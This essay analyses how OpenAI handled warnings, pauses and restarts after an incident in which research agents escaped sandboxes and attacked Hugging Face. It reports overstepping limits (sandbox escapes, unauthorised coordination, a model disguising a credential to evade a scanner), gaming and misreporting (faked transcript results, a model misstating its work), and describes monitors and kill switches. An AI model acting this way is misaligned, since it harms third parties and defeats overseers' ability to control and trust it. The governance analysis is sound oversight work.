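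This complicates the case for delegation. The responders probably knew more about the event than any executive, but they may not have understood how models learn. That knowledge was in other teams at the same level, or not tied to any level of the organisation. Sending the decision upward would have helped only if the person at the top had then consulted the right specialist.

One objection to OpenAI's explanation is that the company had its broad AI Safety Incident Response Plan within days of the late-May sighting at the latest, so it had a written process for handling unusual events. Staff may not have known about the plan, or may have thought it didn't cover training and evaluations. In either case, the failure lay in how people understood and used the plan. The explanation also suits OpenAI, because it attributes much of the failure to the novelty of the event.

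The shorter account says that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to and escalated early signs contributed to the incident, and that some signals "should" have triggered an earlier response. The technical report says only that they "could" have. IANS, a security advisory firm, takes the harsher view in the title of its analysis, *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

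### What would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What it explains best | What it explains poorly | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals split between teams | The July 7 restart | The advice of June 27 | Incident leaders say they would have delayed the restart if they had known about the board |
| Warnings accepted as normal | The advice of June 27 | The quick response on July 5 | Staff had cited earlier cases as a reason to continue |
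| Neither safety nor security | The apparent absence of alignment specialists in June | The failure to use a broad incident plan | Staff had tried to pass the event on and found no team responsible for it |

The split between teams best explains the restart, since OpenAI says that the leaders lacked the information. For the June 27 decision, the evidence does not strongly favour either of the other two explanations. A written record of it would help a great deal in choosing between them. A comment such as "this is only evaluation traffic" would suggest a problem of categories, while "agents do this all the time" would suggest normalisation.

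The explanations can also reinforce each other. People do not usually report what they consider normal, so when one team dismisses a warning, it can later look as if the information simply failed to reach others. If that happened in May and June, a better reporting channel would have changed little, because nobody would have used it. In that case, OpenAI's plan to define which behaviours staff must escalate would be more useful than its plan to centralise incident response, although the two may work well together.

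The June advice may also have been a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. Hacking evaluations are supposed to produce hacking, and the on-call staff may have dealt with many similar alerts that were harmless. OpenAI has not published how many it received or how often it stopped a run because of one. Without those numbers, the decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. Even so, the case for at least telling someone else seems strong, since sending a message disrupts work much less than stopping a run.

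### What the METR and Redwood review could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the outside review with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions and a copy of the main message board. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

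They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the attack was unnecessary even for the agents' own purposes.

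About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, in which an agent made its record show output that its command did not produce. For a company investigating itself, this is one of the more worrying findings. Every example the reviewers found was a small test, but they could not rule out subtler fakes.

Readers can learn very little from the review about why the warnings failed. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The May sightings fell outside that period. The June 27 alert fell within it, but the seven agreed questions covered the models, the agents' behaviour and the evaluation, not what staff had known or decided. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation process and its planned fixes.

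The reviewers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

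They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR has called for wider investigations to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the planned fixes would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

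### What OpenAI has not published

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's technical report does not contain the prompt its researchers gave the agents. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's account, and noted that it omits the agent messages OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. The companion article did print some of the agents' messages and reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did.

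Those records would show how the agents behaved, but explaining why staff let the work continue requires records from the staff themselves. OpenAI has quoted its agents' reasoning at some length but has published none of the reasoning of the late-May team, the June responders or whoever approved the July restart. It could publish that reasoning without naming anyone.

According to the technical report, OpenAI is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents during training and evaluation. The review was still under way on August 26, and it is unclear whether the company has finished it since. OpenAI said the review would lead to further improvements but did not commit to publishing it.

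Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the report, and other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If investigators obtain the incident records from June 27 and July 7, they may learn things about these decisions that the METR and Redwood reviewers were not allowed to ask about.

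## Who can stop the work, and who can restart it?

Since August 2026, OpenAI has expected the staff who answer a severe alert to pause the work unless they can show that the alert is false. This reverses the default on June 27, when the on-call responders in effect needed a reason to stop the hacking evaluation. OpenAI has been much less specific about restarts. It paused work on its strongest models several times in 2026 and gave reasons for resuming, but it has rarely said who approved a restart, and its reasons did not amount to a measurable standard set in advance.

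### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced the rule on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and added detail in its technical report eight days later. A severe alert works like this:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators.
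2. The investigators go through the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. If they find something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes.
4. For the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The people it pages can end the experiment.
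5. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and a pause, even if everyone keeps to the schedule. That would still have been much faster than the response on July 19, when responders took five and a half hours to begin halting runs. A pause half an hour after that day's alert would have come about two hours before agents started reading the company's stored secrets. However, the July 19 alert came from an ordinary security tool, and OpenAI wrote the half-hour limit for alerts from its model monitoring.

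Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes OpenAI's pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own wording is that people are "expected" to do it. In August, OpenAI said it was still building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page. A similar tool at Anthropic instead ends the task first and alerts a person afterwards, according to Nolan.

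The definition of a false alert matters because staff could close an alert as harmless even when the activity is real. The June responders knew that the activity was real but traced it to an evaluation that was supposed to involve hacking, and someone could reason the same way today. To address this, OpenAI has a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. According to OpenAI, these behaviours include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and getting past another company's security controls. The agents' June message board would clearly have qualified. For RL runs, OpenAI also planned thresholds to separate problems that need immediate containment from those that staff can correct during the run or before the next one.

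These triggers belong to a misalignment protocol that OpenAI was adding to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. On August 26 much of it was still a promise, including most of the decision rights:

| Decision | Who may take it, as published in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pause or end an experiment after a severe alert | The safety, security and research staff on call |
| Isolate systems and impose other containment measures | For the new protocol to settle |
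| Coordinate notices to affected parties | For the new protocol to settle |
| Approve restoration | For the new protocol to settle |

OpenAI calls this centralising its incident response. The protocol is centralised, since the same definitions now apply whichever team notices a problem, but the company has delegated the decision to stop an experiment to staff on call. OpenAI describes no role in the half-hour check for executives, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Air traffic controllers handle a computer failure in much the same way, using a response their organisation chose beforehand.

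Paging three teams also makes it more likely that somebody in the discussion understands how models learn, expertise that may have been missing in June. If the teams can't agree that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause by default.

### Is it worth stopping before anyone is sure?

A simple calculation shows when staff should stop the work themselves and when they can afford to wait for a central review. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, D the damage per hour if it is, T the number of hours the review takes, and C the cost of stopping work over a false alert. Waiting has an expected cost of p × D × T. Stopping at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because if the alert is real the work has to stop anyway. Stopping at once is therefore better when

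p × D × T > (1 − p) × C.

In an invented example, 5% of alerts are real, a real problem does $100,000 of damage an hour, and a false stop costs $50,000. Each hour of waiting then has an expected cost of $5,000, and stopping at once has an expected cost of $47,500, so waiting becomes more expensive after 9.5 hours. If the review takes longer than that, staff should stop the work first.

The same condition gives the lowest probability at which an immediate stop is worthwhile, which is C ÷ (C + D × T):

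| Length of the review | Stop at once if the alert is more likely to be real than |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% |
| 2.5 hours | 17% |
| 5.5 hours | 8% |
| 9.5 hours | 5% |

With these numbers, stopping at once for every alert would be wasteful if somebody could give a reliable answer in half an hour. Under OpenAI's compromise, the people on call investigate briefly, then stop the work if they are still unsure. Suppose they can clear 80% of false alerts in 30 minutes. The half hour of possible damage has an expected cost of $2,500, and stopping for the other false alerts adds $9,500. The total of $12,000 is about a quarter of the cost of stopping every time.

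This assumes they never clear a real alert by mistake. If they wrongly clear one in five, and the harm continues for ten days before anyone notices, the expected cost rises by $240,000 (0.05 × 0.2 × $100,000 × 240 hours). This is why the word "conclusively" matters in the rule. After the June 27 alert, agents kept using OpenAI's systems in unauthorised ways for about three weeks.

More sensitive monitoring makes the choice harder, because a monitor that catches more real problems will usually raise more false alarms too, which lowers p. If only 1% of alerts are real, the break-even delay grows from 9.5 hours to 49.5 hours, and staff who follow this calculation would leave almost everything running. But damage rarely grows at a steady rate. An agent that has just left its sandbox (the isolated computer environment it is supposed to work in) may do very little harm in the first hour and a great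 deal once it has collected passwords. The hourly figure should also include harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, because a research team that counts only its own losses will wait too long.

### The September alert

The rule's first publicly known test seems to have come on September 20. During training, an OpenAI research model found a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. According to company figures reported by Business Today, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

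Stopping the run took much longer. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

The responders had 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the run if the alert was severe, as one for reaching the internet from a closed environment surely should be. Perhaps they took the absence of an automatic stop to mean that the system had not classified the event as serious. An unreliable automatic stop can be worse than none, because people who expect it to work may feel less responsible for acting themselves. OpenAI's safety proposals of September 29 included an alert that contacts the person on call and pauses the run automatically.

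OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is more specific than the company's August estimate of more than a day's warning, but it has the same weakness of being made in hindsight. The replay also tested only detection, and in the September run most of the delay came after the problem had been quickly detected.

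### Control Room

On November 9, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models across its research infrastructure. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how it works. When a researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation or an RL experiment, the job's code registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must also have an approved safety case. Each time the job requests output from the model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system marks its number as stopped in Control Room, and the engine then refuses the job's next request.

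According to OpenAI, model output can continue for up to 35 seconds after an instruction to stop. The delay exists because engines briefly rely on stored permissions, since checking every request afresh would create too much traffic. OpenAI says it is trying to eliminate the delay.

The stop works even if the researcher's own code is faulty or ignores it. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI did not want critical protections to depend on that code, because research teams write many different jobs and change them often. There are far fewer inference engines, and they work in more uniform ways.

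Control Room is also "fail-closed", meaning that if the service goes down, the engines refuse every request until it returns. This prevents anyone from defeating a stop by disabling the service that issues it, but one broken service can halt research across the company. The Insider reports that the fail-closed rule already applied to research on frontier models in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The company also checks continually for models running outside the system.

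Control Room should make a false stop cheaper, since staff can stop one job and leave the rest running. If a false stop costs $5,000 instead of $50,000, the break-even delay in the earlier calculation falls from 9.5 hours to 57 minutes. This strengthens the case for letting people on call use narrow stops freely.

The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated monitor decides to intervene, so Control Room would have removed little of September's delay if most of it came from people wondering whether to act. Control Room cuts off the model's output, but the job's own code can keep running, and responders would still have to deal with any password the agent had stolen or program it had left elsewhere. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system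 or how many of those stops were mistakes.

### Restarting the long-horizon model

OpenAI's most detailed account of a restart is *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, a day before the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The account concerns a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff had been using the model internally under monitoring when it began to do things the company's tests had not predicted.

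In one case, the model was instructed to post some results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. It instead followed the task's public guidelines, which asked for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later so that the scanner would not recognise it.

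OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Based on these results, it restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

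This is better evidence than a promise to be careful, because OpenAI tested the fix on the failures that had caused the pause. But the company did not say how much the safeguards caught or the minimum they had to catch. Readers must also take the low-severity label partly on trust. In one missed case, the model tried, for no good reason, to enter other employees' computing environments, but failed. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop in its own environment, and the command failed only because it timed out.

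OpenAI does not name who approved the return to use. When the new monitor pauses a single session, the user reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is convenient and may be sensible for minor interruptions, but it lets the person who most wants the work finished approve the restart.

The approval covered internal use only. At about the same time, OpenAI was running hacking evaluations without comparable monitoring, and the July intrusion came from those evaluations. A restart decision can be sound for the activity under review and still leave the same weakness unfixed in another team.

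### The pauses of August and September

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI says it gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new, more secure environments.

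A separate two-week pause covered RL training of the latest models intended for release. OpenAI wanted time to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. It linked the slowdown to the intrusion and to early evidence that its coming Astra model might have critical hacking ability. It began acting on that evidence on August 7. On August 18, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, and the company's largest planned RL run was on hold. Before starting that run, OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller training runs and evaluations that the model was aligned and the safeguards worked. This was closer to a restart condition set in advance, though OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

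The September escape led to a broader pause in training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models with tools. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to September 2, but The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives September 20. The later date fits OpenAI's statement that it resumed on October 1, after an 11-day pause.

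During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. In one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information without a network connection, through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. The company fixed the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and kept live internet access out of frontier training, where models now practise with stored copies of web pages.

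| Work paused | Length of the pause | Stated grounds for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-horizon model | Not given | In replayed cases, the new safeguards missed only low-severity actions |
| Research workloads that could execute code or use the internet, after July | Varied by workload | Each workload could meet the new security requirements |
| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, by August 18 | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
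| Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 | Attacks by AI agents, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

The clearest test behind the October restart was whether agents had a route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors. OpenAI had found none, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This test allows difficult routes to remain, and allows easy ones if the monitors can see agents using them. Both allowances may be reasonable, since no one can prove that a complex system has no flaws. But the second relies on people stopping a run when the monitors report something, which had gone wrong less than two weeks earlier.

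Outsiders had little chance to question OpenAI's decision to resume training before it took effect. OpenAI publicly described the restart more than three weeks after it happened. The day before OpenAI did so, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. NDTV's report does not make clear whether OpenAI knew of these vulnerabilities when it resumed training.

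These accounts also don't identify who approved any of the restarts. Given the Preparedness Framework's rules, the large ones presumably went to the chief executive or a delegate. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on November 18, says the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It says OpenAI's decisions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by the board committee, so it is unclear which restarts must go to either body.

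Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry rather than case-by-case decisions to slow down.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed on the shelf

In late September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model it had launched less than a month before. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

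OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused that month. The decision was also easier in some respects than a decision to restart. Comparing the model with its predecessor gave the company a fairly clear test, and a model that users can't trust is a poor product. OpenAI also hoped to keep the base model and give it further RL training, so not all the work would be lost. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

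Jain explained the decision in public, but that does not show that she made it. Under the Preparedness Framework as published, she could not have blocked the release on her own if Altman wanted it to go ahead.

### What counts as acceptable risk?

OpenAI now asks for a safety case before any research job uses a model as an agent, so a stopped job would presumably need a valid one to resume. Press accounts of Control Room's launch do not identify who approves safety cases and, more fundamentally, approval has no fixed meaning.

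In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect a safety case to show that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with not posing "unacceptable risk". None of these phrases specifies the level of risk at which a reviewer should refuse approval.

OpenAI's condition for restarting halted work is close to circular. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI therefore decides what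 standard it has to meet, possibly while the work is on hold and delays are mounting.

OpenAI largely conceded the point in its proposals of September 29. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody could see beforehand. The proposals cover only RL training. In them, OpenAI asks for evidence of how developers train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. OpenAI also said it was working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

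This reply explains why a safety case can't yet prove much, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave the target undefined. A company can state what risk it will accept and admit that its evidence is weak. For example, it could require that attacking agents fail in all of 300 attempts to find an undetected route to the internet. If the attempts were independent and resembled real use, that result would give 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt was below about 1%. Neither assumption would quite hold, and a stronger model might succeed where the test agents failed. Even so, a reviewer could check whether the company had met its condition, and people could debate whether 1% was low enough.

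Some of the September proposals could support such conditions. OpenAI suggested tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds at which the results would block further work. It also recommended keeping unalterable records of agents' actions, which would let a later reviewer check the evidence behind a restart.

By December 1, Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed shared industry standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether developers can still monitor what their models do. That is more specific than "acceptable risk", and it fits the company's finding that monitoring gets harder as models improve. But Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

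## Does safety become a separate function, part of research, or a matter for the board?

A limit on AI development only works if somebody can insist on it when others want to go ahead. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president who also led part of its research organisation. This change became public before the company had traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, so it was not a response to the intrusion. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) later oversaw the investigation, but the published accounts of that year's pauses and delays do not attribute any of them to the committee.

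### Three places to put safety

A separate safety unit has its own head, staff and budget, and it reports to the chief executive or someone nearly as senior. Research managers don't set the safety staff's pay, so they will find it harder to overrule the staff or wear them down. NASA, BP and Boeing all chose versions of this design after their disasters. The drawback is that a separate unit is further from the research and may hear about an experiment only when the results are ready.

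Safety staff embedded in research teams know how the researchers trained the model, and they can object to an experiment while it is still easy to change. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, an article on the technology site TNW, gives the argument that embedding involves safety staff in decisions about a model from the start instead of leaving them a final check before launch. It also gives the critics' reply that a team reporting within research has less power to delay or block a product.

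A board committee can overrule the chief executive, which a safety team cannot do, whether it is a separate function or part of research. But directors are part-time and get most of their information from the managers they oversee. They are also too slow for an emergency that develops in minutes.

In a hypothetical year with 100 serious problems, the choice between these designs would depend on how many the developer would notice and fix under each.

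| Design | Problems noticed | Share that lead to action | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded in research | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Separate unit | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Embedded, but a separate safety chief sets pay and promotion | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Board committee alone | 20 | 100% | 20 |

With these numbers, the first two designs do about equally well, and small changes in either column would reverse their order. The mixed design looks best, but only if researchers are as open with a colleague who answers to somebody else as with any other colleague. If they become guarded and the embedded staff notice only 50 problems, the mixed design does no better than a separate unit.

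After an incident, a company therefore needs to know whether its safety staff missed the problem or noticed it but were overruled. OpenAI's June warning fits neither description well, because staff noticed the agents' activity but misjudged what it meant. A more independent safety unit would have helped only if someone had told it about the alert. Putting alignment researchers closer to the people running evaluations seems a better remedy for that failure. Independence matters more when everyone understands the risk but some people still want to launch.

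### The merger came before the incident

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, left in the July reorganisation, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. According to the memo, which Wired obtained and TNW quotes, safety work would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

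Wired published its story on July 10, and Jackson Chen (2026) covered it for Engadget the next day in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Both appeared more than a week before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own evaluation. The damage to the package store had come to light on July 5, but nothing published links it to the merger, and a company would probably need more than five days to plan a change of this size.

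The merger fits better into an older series of reorganisations. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months.

OpenAI had already argued for integration in September 2024, when it said that it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to bring them closer together. It is unclear how much independence the safety teams still had in 2026, especially as TNW counts the merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed them under a research leader.

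After the merger, fewer disagreements will probably reach the chief executive or the board. If safety and research have separate heads who cannot agree about a model, they have to take the dispute to someone above them both. Once both departments report to Glaese, she can settle it herself. This saves time, and she may know more about the model than the chief executive does. But a dispute between two departments is also a warning to senior management, and the board is less likely to hear about one that a vice president has already resolved.

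### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within days of disclosing its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological risk and hacking, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

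OpenAI disputed this on August 18. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW added the denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and reported that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

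Engadget apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) for repeating the claim that OpenAI had disbanded the team. It understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

Both sides say that different people lead the work on different kinds of risk, and nobody disputes that Scandinaro lost the job of leading the whole team. They disagree partly about whether several specialists who report to the head of safety still count as one team.

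Someone still has to put the separate assessments together. A model could fall just short of a worrying level in both hacking and self-improvement and still be dangerous because it combines the two. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could make that judgement. But Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, while a head of preparedness could work full time on catastrophic risks.

Reasonable arguments support the change. In CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Greg Brockman says that it brings research, safety, security and model development closer together. TNW adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. Brockman's explanation and the commercial one can both be true, since a company can want better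 integration and a simpler organisation chart before a share sale.

OpenAI had tried something similar before. In April 2025 a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group had taken over all governance. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had just left as head of preparedness to become an intern on a healthcare team. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to make changes across the company with him. After about five months, Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI.

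Aleksander Madry, the team's first head, also came back. OpenAI had moved him to research on AI reasoning in 2024, and he left in May 2026. In October he announced that he was rejoining the company to work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on the pace of AI progress and how it should affect the company's strategy (Infobae, *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa*, 2026). Madry said that making increasingly capable AI safe now had to be a central priority.

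Madry's return is evidence of greater concern at the top, but Infobae does not mention him having the power to stop anything. He may have a lot of influence even so. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. If so, some of the safety function's authority came from Madry himself and would not have passed automatically to a successor.

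### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

A board can have less power over management than its legal rights suggest. The board of the OpenAI nonprofit had the formal authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive, and did so on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

The directors could not make Altman's dismissal last. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, said it would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who joined them. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

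The people who could leave and take most of the company's value with them held the real authority. The episode also shows how little a board may know about its company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

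Dismissing a popular chief executive is also about the most drastic thing a board can do. Delaying a model's release by a month threatens far fewer people's jobs and shares, so employees would have less reason to revolt. A board that couldn't make a dismissal last might still be able to enforce a delay if it knew about the problem before launch.

### What the Safety and Security Committee has done since

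OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its original members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and several senior employees, so the committee was partly overseeing its own members' work. Altman left when it became independent that September.

OpenAI gave the committee its power to delay releases "along with the full board", so it is unclear whether the committee can order a delay on its own. TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, but under the Preparedness Framework, management makes the decision and the board can reverse it. Either way, the directors can prevent a launch if they act together and in time.

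The committee reviewed the launch criteria and safety test results for the o1 model in 2024. OpenAI's announcement does not mention any changes that the committee demanded, so it shows only that the committee took part. A review can matter even if the directors approve everything, because managers may prepare more carefully when they expect questions.

The committee's documented role in 2026 is similarly vague. When OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, it said its review would take place "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". "Oversight" could mean that the directors chose the questions and interviewed staff, or that they received a weekly briefing.

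By September 11 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about how he viewed the company's approach to safety. Directors often have good reasons to stay silent during an investigation, but their silence means outsiders cannot tell whether the committee disagreed with management about anything.

The committee's information also depends on how the company organises safety. OpenAI said in 2024 that members would meet regularly with representatives of its safety and security teams and hear from company leaders. Meeting these teams gives directors a second source if managers leave something out. Since the merger, however, the safety staff they meet have reported to a vice president who is also responsible for research. Those staff may still be frank, but directors would have more reason to trust their answers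 if the committee had a say in appointing and dismissing the head of safety.

The board gained expertise in September, when it added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the board of the company's commercial arm (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates.

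A director with Christiano's background can spot gaps in a technical briefing that others would miss. That could increase the committee's real authority even though its formal powers stayed the same. Christiano said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### The White House accord

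On September 29, 2026, the heads or other senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It combines elements of all three designs. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This includes checking that they do not break into other systems.
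2. An internal team tests whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and sees that the company deals with the problems they find.

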